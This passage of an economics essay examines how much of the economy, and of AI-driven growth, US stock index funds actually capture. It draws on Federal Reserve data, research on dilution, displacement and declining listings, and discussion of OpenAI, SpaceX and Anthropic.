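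Many families in between have some savings but hold little stock. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) reports that among stock-owning families in the bottom half, the median holding in 2022 was only $12,600. Pew Research Center reports that 66% of White families owned stock in 2022, compared with 39% of Black and 28% of Hispanic families. Among owners, the median holding was $67,800 for White families, $24,500 for Hispanic families and $16,500 for Black families. Automatic enrolment can raise ownership rates fairly quickly, but the size of a family's holdings depends on how much it can set aside and for how long, unless someone else makes the deposits, as a government does when it opens an investment account for every newborn.

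## What a stock index leaves out of the economy

Money paid into an index fund buys listed companies, whether it comes from a worker, an employer or a government. What a saver misses depends first on how much of the economy's business those companies make up. That fraction is the index's coverage:

coverage = value of the companies in the index ÷ value of all businesses in the economy.

The numerator is easy to calculate because listed shares have a price every trading day, but the denominator must be estimated. For the United States, the best estimate comes from the Financial Accounts, the Federal Reserve's quarterly record of what each part of the economy owns and owes.

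### How much of American business is listed

American listed shares were worth $83.1 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *L.224 Corporate equities* (2026). That total includes $13.6 trillion of shares in exchange-traded and similar funds, which mostly own other listed companies, so including them counts those companies twice. The same table values private corporations at $13.2 trillion, and the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) values businesses that are not corporations at another $16.3 trillion.

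| Kind of business | Value at end of 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | $69.5 trillion | 70% |
| Private S corporations | $10.6 trillion | 11% |
| Private C corporations | $2.7 trillion | 3% |
| Partnerships and sole owners | $16.3 trillion | 16% |

A fund that holds every listed American company therefore covers about 70%. S&P describes the S&P 500 as roughly 80% of the listed market by value, so a fund that tracks it covers about 56%.

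Most of the missing 30% was never likely to join an index. An S corporation generally pays no federal income tax, because its owners report its profits on their own tax returns, but it may have no more than 100 shareholders. Many car dealers and building firms are S corporations. Partnerships include law firms and many owners of rental property. Mortgages make up 70% of the debt of unincorporated businesses, so much of what they own is probably land and buildings. The start-ups that worry Millidge and Patel are nearly all C corporations, the usual legal form for a company with outside investors, and private C corporations make up only 3% of business value.

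That 3% is uncertain because private shares rarely change hands. The Fed has to infer their value, largely from tax records and the prices of similar listed companies, and its revisions are large. By June 2026 it had cut its estimate of the value of all private corporations' shares at the end of 2025 to $11.9 trillion (Federal Reserve, *All Domestic Sectors; Closely Held Corporate Equities; Liability, Market Value Levels*, 2026). In September it valued the shares of private C corporations alone at $3.0 trillion (Federal Reserve, *All Domestic Sectors; Closely Held C Corporation Corporate Equities; Liability*, 2026).

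In the last quarter of 2025, investors bought shares at prices that valued OpenAI at $500 billion and SpaceX at $800 billion. The Fed's estimate of $3.0 trillion is probably too low, because those two companies would make up 44% of it, leaving little for thousands of others. But a higher estimate would barely change coverage. With the June total for private corporations, coverage is 71%, and another $2 trillion of start-ups would bring it back to 70%.

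### Homes, wages and Roll's critique

Businesses are only part of what people own. American homes were worth $47.9 trillion at the end of 2025, or $34.1 trillion after subtracting mortgages. If housing counts as part of the economy's wealth, listed companies' share of that wealth falls to about 52%.

An index fund can't buy a small share of every family's house. Many savers own one whole house instead, and Trammell and Patel doubt that it will bring them much of the gain from AI. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. They argue that a cheap house contributes nothing to the production of computers, robots or energy, and that most of its value doesn't lie in the land. The median American house costs $411,000, which could buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

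Most working people's largest asset is their future pay, which economists call human capital. Owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of income in rich countries. Suppose they receive 40% and workers 60%, and that a dollar of future wages is worth as much today as a dollar of future profit or rent. Human capital is then worth one and a half times as much as all other assets combined, and listed companies make up only about a fifth of the total.

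This omission matters a lot if AI replaces labour. Trammell and Patel expect the owners of robots to receive nearly all income once production no longer depends on workers. An index fund gives a worker some protection, but at a 7% return, the median American retirement balance of $106,000 would earn about $7,400 a year, far less than most wages.

The American economist Richard Roll raised the general problem in 1977. Economists had been testing Sharpe's theory, in which the best mix of risky assets is the market itself, by using a stock index to represent the market. Roll objected that the theory concerns every asset anyone can own, including houses and human capital, and that nobody can observe that full portfolio. A test that uses a stock index therefore tests only the index, and either the index or the full portfolio could be an excellent mix when the other is not.

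Savers face a practical version of Roll's problem. If an index fell steadily behind the wealth of the whole economy, a fund that tracked it would still appear to be meeting its stated goal.

### Has the private share grown?

Coverage of 70% would be less reassuring if it had once been much higher, and Trammell and Patel believe something like this has happened. They write that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of their essay, a trend they call the "privatization of returns".

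According to a footnote in the essay, the ratio is the value of private companies' shares, excluding financial companies and property trusts, divided by the total assets of all non-financial corporations. The ratio is 6.8% in 2000 and 17.3% in 2025 using current data from the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Closely Held Corporate Equities; Liability, Level* (2026) and *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Total Assets, Level* (2026). The Fed has revised its figures since the essay appeared, which may explain why these results differ from the essay's. Including property trusts changes the ratio little.

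The rise is real, but the ratio isn't a true share because it divides the estimated market value of companies' equity by the value of everything corporations own. That total includes assets bought with borrowed money but leaves out much of the know-how and future profit that shareholders pay for. When share prices rise faster than the value of buildings and equipment, the ratio goes up for private and listed companies alike. For listed companies it rose from 54% to 89% over the same years, so the two "shares" in 2025 add up to 107%.

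A like-for-like measure divides private companies' equity by all corporate equity, as reported in the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Level* (2026). The table's last column also counts unincorporated firms, using the Federal Reserve's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Proprietors' Equity in Noncorporate Business, Level*, to show the coverage of listed companies outside finance.

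| End of year | Private equity ÷ corporate assets | Private equity ÷ all corporate equity | Listed equity ÷ all business equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.8% | 11.2% | 64% |
| 2008 | 7.5% | 20.1% | 48% |
| 2016 | 13.0% | 19.8% | 58% |
| 2025 | 17.3% | 16.2% | 68% |

On the like-for-like measure, private companies' share rose between 2000 and 2008, as listed shares fell from the dot-com peak into a financial crisis, and has fallen somewhat since 2016. Coverage was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2000. It moves mainly with the stock market, so the choice of starting year matters a lot, and 2000 was an extreme one.

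These figures are evidence against a steep shift toward private companies, but they can't rule out one among AI companies, because an estimate based on the prices of listed companies would barely change if only a few private ones boomed. Coverage also describes a single point in time, not where past growth took place. A start-up that grows from nothing to $500 billion adds little to the total for most of its time as a private company. If it then lists, coverage rises, even though all of that growth took place outside the index.

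### Owning private companies through listed ones

Listed companies own parts of private ones, so an index fund has indirect stakes in companies outside its index. If a fund owns a fraction *f* of every listed company, and listed companies together own a fraction *s* of a private one, the fund indirectly owns *f* × *s* of it.

After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it, OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. All listed American companies were then worth about $68 trillion, so a saver with $10,000 in a fund that held all of them owned one part in 6.8 billion of each company. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, and the same fraction of it would have been worth $74. Through Microsoft she owned 27% of that, or $20, if Microsoft's share price fully reflected its stake. If OpenAI had doubled in value, she would have gained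 another $20, or 0.2% of her investment.

A global fund would have indirectly held a little more of OpenAI, because Tokyo-listed SoftBank owned about 11% of the company by the end of 2025. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also had large listed shareholders before it went public. Court documents showed in early 2025 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned 14%. Amazon had invested $8 billion but did not publish its percentage. Such stakes shrink whenever the private company sells new shares, unless the listed owner buys enough of them to keep its percentage.

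Listed companies also profit by selling to private ones. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, nearly twice the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, although only part of that revenue becomes profit. Trammell and Patel mention bank deposits as another link, since banks lend savers' money to private firms. But depositors earn a fixed rate of interest no matter how fast those firms grow.

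Index investors indirectly got roughly a quarter of the exposure to OpenAI that full ownership would have brought, because a few large technology companies happened to invest in it. That is too much to ignore, though Patel largely overlooks it in describing a "golden window". Index funds give savers no such exposure to a start-up backed only by its founders and a venture capital fund.

### Two percent dilution

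Part of an economy's growth comes from new companies, and the owners of existing shares have no claim on that part. "Earnings Growth: The Two Percent Dilution", a 2003 paper by the American investment writers William Bernstein and Robert Arnott, made this point to dispute a belief from the 1990s boom that profits per share could grow faster than the economy for decades. During the 20th century, share prices and dividends grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy.

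They also measured the dilution by comparing the total value of a stock market with an index of its share prices. Both rise when existing shares gain value, but only the total value rises when companies issue shares or join the exchange, so the gap between the two growth rates measures how fast new shares are added. In many countries this gap also averaged 2% a year or more.

If the economy grows at 5% a year and the value of existing shares grows at 3%, then after 30 years the economy is 4.3 times its original size and the shares are worth 2.4 times their original value. Relative to the economy, the shareholders' holdings are then 56% as large as they were at the start.

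But this comparison leaves out dividends. If the shares also pay 2% a year in dividends and the owner reinvests them, $10,000 grows to about $44,000, slightly more than the $43,200 it would have reached at the economy's growth rate. An index fund that reinvests dividends spends part of them on the new companies entering its index, which is how its owners keep up with the economy. A retiree who lives on the dividends falls behind, as does a family that spends them over several generations. Bernstein and Arnott directed their two percent figure at people forecasting share prices. It is a limit on growth per share and doesn't mean that a patient saver must lose ground.

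The Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Transactions* (2026) shows that net share issuance by American non-financial corporations was negative in every year from 2021 to 2025. Over those five years, they retired about $2 trillion more in shares than they issued, through buybacks and cash takeovers. Savers who kept their shares ended up with a larger fraction of the companies that remained.

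This doesn't quite answer Bernstein and Arnott, because the Fed counts money changing hands. When a large private company lists, it may sell few new shares, but all its tradable shares can then enter the index, and the fund has to hold a smaller share of its money in other companies. A single very large listing can cause more of this dilution than a year of ordinary share sales.

### New money and lost customers

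Selling new shares at a fair price dilutes the existing owners' percentage stake but doesn't reduce its value. Suppose a company has 10 million shares at $10 each, so it is worth $100 million. If it sells 1 million new shares at $10, it receives $10 million in cash and is now worth $110 million. The old owners hold about 91% of it, which is still worth $100 million. They lose only if the company sells the shares too cheaply or wastes the money.

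When a new company takes business from existing ones, their shareholders suffer a real loss, called displacement. In the earlier example, a fund owns a thousandth of a $1.55 billion market made up of a bakery chain, a railway and a chip maker. Suppose a robot maker grows from nothing to $450 million while still private, and that $300 million of this is new value while $150 million comes from profits the three listed companies would otherwise have earned. The listed companies are then worth $1.4 billion, and the fund's holding falls from $1.55 million to $1.4 million, a loss of about 10%. When the robot maker lists, the fund can buy its shares at the full price, but it can't recover the $150,000 it lost.

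The fund's share of all business value has fallen further, by 24%, because the total is now $1.85 billion. Most of that drop comes from value the fund never had. The 10% fall reduces what a saver can buy. The rest matters if she cares about her position relative to the robot maker's owners, or if she is competing with them for scarce things such as land.

Trammell and Patel think displacement is common. They cite research attributing a significant part of each year's growth to small firms that grow very quickly, largely by taking market share from older ones. Chegg, a listed company that sold homework help, is an early example of displacement by AI. It lost almost half its value on one day in May 2023 after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was hurting growth.

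But new technology can also make existing companies more valuable. The researchers Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert, Bledi Taska and Miao Ben Zhang studied listed American firms after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Daily stock returns were about 0.4 percentage points higher at firms where generative AI could help with or take over more of the employees' work. This fits Imas's comparison with electricity, in which the gain goes to companies that use the technology. The result covers a short period and reflects investors' expectations, so it does not establish who eventually made the profits.

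Customers also take a large part of the gain. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while nearly all the rest went to buyers, mainly through lower prices. A saver who loses a little on Chegg shares may have a child who now gets the same help for free. Trammell and Patel accept the historical pattern but add that a technology's developers tend to keep more of its product than the average firm does.

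### What no index could hold

Savers would still miss part of the gain even if every company went public on the day it was founded, according to "Left Behind", a 2020 paper by the economists Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Noah Stoffman.

Their model has two kinds of technical progress. One makes existing equipment more productive and so benefits the companies that own it. The other works only through new equipment and new projects, which compete with the old ones and make them less valuable. People get ideas for new projects at random. Someone with an idea needs capital to carry it out, so she gives a company's shareholders part of the proceeds and keeps the rest.

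In the model, people can't sell claims on ideas they haven't had yet, so they can't insure one another by each trading part of any future windfall for a small share of everyone else's. This seems realistic, since a buyer could hardly make the seller have the ideas or check whether she was hiding them. A wave of innovation therefore makes a few households much richer and leaves most with a smaller share of the economy, even those that own stock in the innovating companies.

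Investors' fear of being left behind by innovation may explain some puzzles about share prices. Investors with this fear will pay extra for stocks that do well in a wave of innovation and accept a lower average return on them. They will also demand a high average return for holding the market as a whole, because it loses value when they are already falling behind. Both patterns appear in long runs of American data, though economists have proposed many other explanations for them.

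Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applied similar reasoning to AI in a short 2025 paper, "Hedging the AI Singularity". Investors may bid up AI stocks as insurance against an upheaval in which AI ruins their other sources of income, even if they don't expect the stocks to do well on average. This insurance works only if the gains go to listed AI companies rather than private ones.

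Even an index fund that held the winners could fall in price for a time. Trammell and Patel expect its dividends to rise with automation, but they cite a 2025 paper by Trevor Chow and colleagues on why prices might not. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates rise, and higher rates make distant profits worth less today.

Part of the gap between an index and the economy would therefore remain even if companies listed earlier. Savers would get more of a company's growth after it first sells shares, but the founder would still keep the reward for having had the idea.

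### The landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge takes this reasoning much further. He asks whether humanity could live off its capital in an economy run by AI systems, and compares humanity to Europe's landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the land, dominated politics and had money to invest just when factories, canals and railways needed it. Over the next one or two centuries they became a minor force, in many countries peacefully.

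Millidge gives several reasons. The valuable form of capital changed from land to factories, which landlords did not understand. Many founders of the new firms began with a small loan, reinvested their profits and never needed to offer outsiders a share. When founders did seek investors, they knew more about the business than the investors did, so they could often keep more than the minimum they would have accepted to go ahead. Millidge calls this leakage. He argues that shareholders have little control anyway, because managers know more than they do and care more about any one company.

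He says that even a small leak of value to newcomers eventually leaves the original owners with little. If 1% of value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners have 99% after one round, 90% after ten and 37% after a hundred. He thinks the true leak is far larger and that existing owners probably receive less than half of the value.

He doesn't define a round, and the result depends heavily on whether the newcomers get 1% of all wealth or 1% of the growth. Suppose they get a fraction *l* of the growth, and their shares then shrink as later newcomers arrive, just as other owners' shares do. Once the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the original owners hold a fraction *G*^(−*l*) of it.

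| Growth of the economy | Left to original owners if 1% of growth leaks | If 40% leaks | If 50% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 98% | 40% | 32% |
| 100 times | 95% | 16% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 93% | 6% | 3% |

On this reading, a 1% leak hardly matters. A 40% leak corresponds to the earlier example, in which existing shares grow at 3% in a 5% economy and the dividends are spent. The formula doesn't include time, so faster growth doesn't change the owners' share after a given expansion, but they reach it sooner. They also become much richer in absolute terms. If half the growth leaks away while the economy grows 100-fold, their share falls to a tenth of its original size, but they have ten times what they began with. Millidge agrees that people with capital would probably do well in this sense, but he is concerned about their loss of power.

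British history only partly supports him. Aristocrats could not have bought an index of early industry, because the cotton mills were mostly family firms and partnerships. The law restricted companies with tradable shares until 1825, and founders could not easily set up one with limited liability until the 1850s. But canals and railways sold shares to the public, including landowners, and some landowners also started ventures of their own. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines.

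The aristocracy also lasted longer than Millidge suggests. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of the very richest people in Britain until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Their decline accelerated when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents, and later governments taxed inheritances heavily. A diversified portfolio would have protected them from falling rents, but their heirs would still have owed the taxes.

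AI developers also differ from the factory owner who starts with a small loan. They spend billions on computing before they make a profit, and they have to sell shares to pay for it. If founders sell a fifth of the company in each of five funding rounds, they keep only 33%. Most of the later growth then goes to investors who already had capital, contrary to Millidge's account.

Those investors are mainly venture funds, technology companies, governments and the very rich. Existing owners of capital as a whole may therefore miss only a modest share of the gains, while index fund investors miss a large share. Millidge's argument is stronger for savers who own only listed shares than for owners of capital in general.

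Millidge expects AI systems that act for themselves to build up their own wealth, which is why he wants to prevent autonomous AI populations from forming. Trammell and Patel instead assume that people will own the AI systems, including those that start companies. New founders now break up old fortunes by growing rich at their expense, but that would stop once the entrepreneurs were "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". The AI's owner would receive the founder's share, and a saver's portion of it would depend on whether that owner had sold stock to the public.

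## Why fewer companies are listed on stock exchanges

American stock exchanges list about half as many domestic companies as they did in the 1990s. *Are there too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025) counts 8,025 at the peak in 1996, 4,102 in 2012 and 4,315 in 2023. *The Number of Operating Companies Listed on Nasdaq and the NYSE*, by the finance professor Jay Ritter, uses a narrower definition and counts 7,451 in mid-1997, 3,631 in early 2013 and 3,657 at the end of 2025. According to LexBlog, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) counted 3,929 for 2024, up from a low of 3,542 in 2018. Nearly all of the fall came before 2013, so the AI boom did not cause it.

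Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2015), in *The U.S. listing gap*, which became a journal article in 2017, tested whether the American count was unusual by comparing it with the counts of other countries from 1990 to 2012. They expected a country to have more listed companies per person if it was richer, and if its laws did more to stop insiders from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense. Their equation is roughly

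ln(listed companies per million people) = *y* + *a* × (legal protection) + *b* × ln(GDP per person),

where *y* takes a different value each year and a further term picks out the United States. With data up to 2023, *b* is 0.66. If two countries protect shareholders equally well and one is 10% richer, the richer one should have about 6% more listed companies per person. The listing gap is the number of companies that the equation predicts for the United States minus the number it actually has.

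The gap averaged about zero in the 1990s, passed 5,000 companies by 2012 and reached 7,162 in 2023. By then the United States had 12.9 listed companies per million people, down from 29.8 in 1996, while other developed countries averaged 24.5.

This is good evidence that the United States diverged from similar countries, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The equation explains only about half of the variation between countries. It also implies that the United States should have had almost 11,500 listed companies in 2023, over 40% more than at its peak.

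### Fewer arrivals and more departures

The number of listed companies fell from 1997 to 2012 because 8,327 companies left the exchanges and only about 4,400 joined. Mergers accounted for 4,957 of the departures. Exchanges removed most of the other companies, usually because they had become too small or had lost money for too long. Few companies left by choice.

Doidge and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if companies had joined and left stock exchanges at their average rates for 1975 to 1996. The gap disappeared only when they used the earlier rates for both. They attributed 54% of the gap to fewer companies joining and 46% to more companies leaving. If mergers had continued at their earlier rate, 1,655 fewer companies would have left.

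American companies have become less likely to list on a stock exchange. Of firms with at least 20 employees, 1.23% were listed in 1996, 0.59% in 2012 and 0.65% in 2022. According to *The listing gap* (Stulz, 2026), a firm with at least 1,000 employees had a better than 80% chance of being listed fifty years ago and has about a 50% chance now. A shortage of businesses does not explain the lack of new listings, because the total number of American firms grew. The decline of particular industries does not explain it either, because the number of listed firms fell in 48 of the 49 industries examined.

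Companies left the exchanges more slowly after 2012, partly because those that remained were larger and less likely to fail. The number of listed companies rose by 864 between 2019 and 2021, partly because of the popularity of shell companies that list first and then merge with a private business. Many of the new companies did badly, and the exchanges lost 458 companies over the next two years.

### The number of companies and their value

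The number of listed companies fell by 46% between 1996 and 2023, but their total value almost tripled, from $16.5 trillion to $49 trillion in 2023 dollars. The average company's value grew from $2 billion to $11 billion.

The total value of listed companies should matter much more to an index holder than their number. If the bakery chain in the earlier example bought the railway with its own shares, the exchange would list one fewer company, but the fund would still own a thousandth of the same bakeries and trains. Small companies also add little to the total value. If 3,700 more companies worth $200 million each had been listed in 2023, the number of listed companies would have roughly doubled, but the market's value would have risen by only 1.5%.

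The number of listed companies matters to savers mainly as a sign that companies list late or never. Since 46 companies made half of the past century's net gain, how much savers lose depends on whether the few biggest winners list, and on how much those companies are already worth when they do.

Savers can also lose from the changes that raise share prices. Doidge and colleagues cite research by Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson, who attributed 40% of the stock market's return from 1989 to 2017 to a shift of rewards towards shareholders and 25% to economic growth. A worker with a small index fund may have lost more in wages from that shift than she gained on her shares.

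### How old companies are when they list

*Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) reports how old American companies have been at their IPOs since 1980, excluding shell companies, companies with very low share prices and some other types.

| Years | IPOs per year | Median age at IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 205 | 8 years |
| 1990–1998 | 402 | 9 years |
| 1999–2000 | 428 | 5 years |
| 2001–2025 | 113 | 11 years |

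The median age of companies at listing was 14 years in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Since 2001, the typical company has listed only two years later in its life than one in the 1990s, though the delay looks much longer in comparisons with the dot-com years.

Companies have also often been larger when they listed. The median technology company going public had yearly sales of $33 million in 1996, measured in 2024 dollars, and more than $200 million in every year from 2017 to 2021, though the figure fell to $90 million in 2025. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets Through Regulatory Simplification*, SEC chair Paul Atkins says that companies now tend to list after their fourth or fifth major round of private investment, whereas thirty years ago they would have listed at the equivalent of today's second or third.

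A company's age when it lists is a poor guide to how much of its growth savers have missed. Amazon listed in 1997, three years after its founding, at a value of about $440 million. Anthropic listed in November 2026, when it was only five years old and younger than most companies at their IPOs, but it was already worth more than $1 trillion.

### Private money became easier to raise

In October 1996, Congress passed the National Securities Markets Improvement Act, which made it easier to raise money without listing. Before the act, a private company selling shares to investors in several states had to satisfy each state's securities laws. The act exempted the most common kind of private offering from those laws. Venture capital and private equity funds had also been limited to 100 investors before they had to register with the SEC and disclose their holdings, and the act let them take money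 from many more if those investors were wealthy.

Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2019), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, looked for the law's effect on start-ups with venture capital, which make up less than 1% of private firms but accounted for 42% of American IPOs between 1990 and 2016. If the law mattered, it should have helped mature start-ups most, because they need more money than young ones and are more likely to look for it in other states. After 1996, mature start-ups did become more likely than young ones to raise money from out of state and to raise large sums.

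There is convincing evidence that the act increased the supply of private money, although the internet boom began at about the same time and could have produced the same pattern. The effect was strongest where the act removed the biggest obstacle, in states whose securities laws had differed most from those of other states. It also appeared among American start-ups but not foreign ones. Mature start-ups raised $1.3 billion privately in 1995, $7.7 billion in 2000 and $33 billion in 2015.

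More private money allowed companies to stay private, and Ewens and Farre-Mensa think founders chose to because they wanted to keep control. Venture investors usually prefer an IPO, which lets them sell their shares, but founders had gained bargaining power as more investors competed to fund them. Founders who still owned a large stake a year after their first funding round were less likely to list or sell the company later. The typical time from first venture funding to IPO rose from about four years in the 1990s to seven.

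The two economists claim only that the act probably contributed to the decline in IPOs. Their evidence covers only start-ups with venture capital, and it does little to explain why so many listed companies left the exchanges.

### The limit on shareholders

Until 2012, an American company with more than $10 million in assets and 500 shareholders had to publish regular financial reports, whether or not it was listed. A growing technology company that paid its staff in shares could reach the shareholder limit quickly. It then bore much of the cost of being public without the benefits, so it had little reason to stay private. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, each after reaching or nearing the limit.

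The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, of whom fewer than 500 may be non-accredited investors. Accreditation depends mainly on wealth or income. The Act also excluded from the count employees who received their shares as pay. The number of listed companies had nearly stopped falling by 2012, so the change came too late to explain the decline. But it removed a deadline for companies with thousands of employees, so it probably matters more for a company the size of SpaceX than for the total number of listed companies.

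### The cost of being listed

Executives and venture capitalists often blame regulation for the decline in listings. Steve Brotman, who runs a venture capital firm, argues in *I've spent 25 years in venture capital* (2026) that compliance costs and shareholder lawsuits have made going public irrational for many companies. He points out that a $10 million legal fight can badly damage a company worth $100 million, even if the claim is weak. Brotman wants looser rules on who may invest in private companies, but the costs he describes are real. *Private retreat* (2020), by the British economics consultancy Oxera, puts the financial cost of listing at 5% to 15% of the money raised, and usually more for small offerings.

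The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law most often blamed for the decline in listings, came too late to have started it. Doidge and colleagues estimate that the listing gap opened in 1999 and had reached 2,677 companies by 2002. The act tightened financial controls at listed companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but the smallest companies were exempt from its most expensive requirements for several years.

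These costs are difficult to measure because companies may exaggerate them when lobbying for lighter rules, and regulators may overlook costs that are hard to count, such as having to reveal useful information to competitors. Kairong Xiao and Michael Ewens instead inferred the costs from companies' behaviour, according to Columbia Business School. Many rules apply only to companies above a certain size, so those that stay just below the threshold give some indication of how much they would sacrifice to avoid the rules. *VC & the Decline of IPOs* (2026) cites recent evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley accounts for roughly 7% of the decline. Other researchers give it more weight. For example, a model by the economist Filip Stanek implies that the act halved the value to a company of being able to list. Even so, the timing makes it hard to treat regulation as the main cause.

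### Selling to a larger company

In 2013 the economists Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu proposed that a small company now gains more by selling to a large one than by growing on its own, because the buyer can bring its product to market faster. YouTube, for example, sold itself to Google in 2006, less than two years after its founding. Their theory would explain why so few small companies list and why so many that do are soon taken over.

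Doidge and colleagues object that the same advantages should exist in other countries, where the number of listed companies did not collapse, and that large American companies also became less likely to list. Weak enforcement of competition law might explain why the United States differs, since it makes takeovers easier there than elsewhere.

Eckbo and Lithell (2025) argue in *Merger-Driven Listing Dynamics* that the usual count of listed companies is misleading. They kept counting a company after a listed company bought it, reasoning that the public still owned the business. On that measure, both the decline in listings since 1996 and the American listing gap disappear.

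This way of counting is more useful for someone with an index fund. Investors in an S&P 500 fund owned part of YouTube from the day Google bought it, probably years before YouTube would have listed on its own. But they lose their stake in a listed company if a private buyer acquires it. In almost every year since 2003, investment vehicles such as private equity funds have made more than a fifth of all acquisitions of listed companies.

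In *Listing Gaps, Merger Waves, and the Privatization of American Equity Finance*, Lattanzio, Megginson and Sanati also attribute the listing gap mainly to mergers, in particular a wave of them between 1997 and 2001. That conflicts with the finding by Doidge and colleagues that a shortage of new listings accounts for more than half of the gap. The merger wave fits well with the steep early fall in the number of listed companies. But the gap in 2002 was little more than a third of its size in 2023, so companies' reluctance to list in later years needs another explanation.

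### Companies that outsiders cannot judge

Software, research and skilled teams are much harder for a bank or a small shareholder to value than a factory, and these intangible assets make up a growing part of what companies own. In a 2017 paper, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz showed that the average American listed company had come to spend more on research and development than on buildings and equipment. A company that explains its research to the public in detail also informs its competitors, so it may do better to show the work privately to a few large investors, who can study it closely and keep it secret.

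Biotechnology companies complicate this account. They own little except research, yet Ritter's figures show that life science companies made up almost a quarter of American IPOs from 2001 to 2025. Their median age was six years, and more than half had no sales. According to Stulz, a company can often patent what it learns from research, but it usually cannot patent its working methods or its employees' skills, and employees can leave. This difference may explain why so many biotechnology companies go public, since outsiders can read their patents and the results of their drug trials. Intangible assets therefore seem to keep a company private mainly when outsiders cannot check them.

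AI developers fall in between. They keep their training methods secret and depend on researchers rivals want to hire, but anyone can test the models they sell.

The decline has several causes. Mergers explain most of the departures. Private money and founders' wish for control best explain why the most valuable start-ups wait to list, and these two causes matter most to an index holder. Intangible assets probably add to the delay, but their effect is harder to separate from that of the other causes.

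### London

Like the United States, France has lost listed companies, with the number falling from 1,185 in 2000 to 457 in 2018. The total outside the United States rose from 30,734 in 1996 to 39,427 in 2012, but much of that growth was in Asia, which now has 58% of the world's listed companies, according to the OECD's *Global public markets and corporate ownership*.

In London, the number of listed companies fell by about 40% between 2008 and 2021, according to a review that Jonathan Hill led for the British government. AIM, the London exchange's market for smaller companies, had almost 1,700 companies in 2007 and fewer than 700 by 2025. Oxera doubts that regulation was the main reason there either.

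Companies that delist outside the United States tend to leave the stock market altogether instead of joining another listed company, so their departure is more often a real loss to the local index. The chip designer Arm was one of Britain's most valuable technology companies when SoftBank bought it in 2016, and British index funds received cash for their shares. When Arm listed again in 2023, it chose New York, so a fund that tracked only British companies missed its growth during the AI boom. In 2024 Britain's regulator made it easier for founders to keep extra votes after listing and dropped the requirement for shareholders to approve most large deals.

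### Will AI companies stay private?

Trammell and Patel expect private ownership to become more common, for two reasons. As technology advances, more of a company's value will probably lie in intangible assets, which large private investors can assess better than small public ones. Wealth may also become so concentrated that listing is no longer worth the cost. Companies pay for an IPO to reach more investors, and if a few people owned nearly everything, few companies would pay to reach the small amount of money everyone else held.

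They also suggest that AI could reverse the trend by making intangible assets easier to value, or by making it cheaper to pool many people's small savings into an investment large enough for a private company to accept. They say the outcome depends on whether these improvements outpace the forces that keep companies private, and they doubt that the rich will ever lose their advantage entirely.

AI seems more likely to help with pooling than with valuation. An AI analyst could read every public document about a company at almost no cost, but not what the company kept secret. Companies would still have a reason to show their best work only to investors they choose.

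The 2026 listings are evidence against the forecast, at least for now. SpaceX went public in June and Anthropic in November, in the largest IPO on record. In the first half of the year, 208 IPOs raised over $137 billion, compared with 180 that raised over $27 billion a year earlier (SEC, 2026). The number of IPOs rose by only 16% while the money raised grew about fivefold, so a few very large companies must account for most of the increase in money raised.

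Developing AI costs so much that even the richest private investors may be unwilling to fund all of it at a price the founders will accept. Companies also still have reason to seek ordinary savers' money, because households outside the richest 1% own 46% of the stock that American households hold.

But the need for capital led these companies to list only very late. Private investors had already valued SpaceX at $800 billion, so savers with index funds missed that growth except through other listed companies. The pressure to list could also fade if a developer earned enough to pay for its own data centres, though its employees and early investors might still want a market in which to sell their shares. Two large listings in 2026 are also weak evidence about the world Trammell and Patel describe, in which machines do nearly all the work and wealth is far more concentrated than it is today.

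### Rules meant to bring companies back

Atkins has made reviving IPOs a central aim at the SEC. According to Semafor's *Public markets 'worth reviving'* (2025), he promised to cut disclosure requirements in a speech at the New York Stock Exchange in December 2025, and had earlier supported letting companies report earnings twice a year instead of quarterly.

In May 2026, the SEC proposed the largest change, which would let many more companies disclose less. Companies would qualify if the shares that outside investors can trade are worth less than $2 billion, up from $700 million. They could leave out the section on business risks, simplify what they report about executives' pay and provide two years of past accounts instead of three. The proportion of companies with lighter requirements would rise from 52% to 81%, according to CFi.CN's *SEC主席推动IPO规则改革 鼓励更多公司加快上市* (2026), a Chinese news report.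 It also cites an accounting professor who expects few extra IPOs and worries that investors will find it harder to see long-term trends.

Other proposals would reduce shareholders' influence or what they know about executives:

- In September the SEC moved to scrap its rules on proposals that shareholders put to a company's annual vote, as reported by Beyoud (2026), in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*.
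- It later proposed that companies disclose the pay of fewer senior officers and fewer of their perks, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*.
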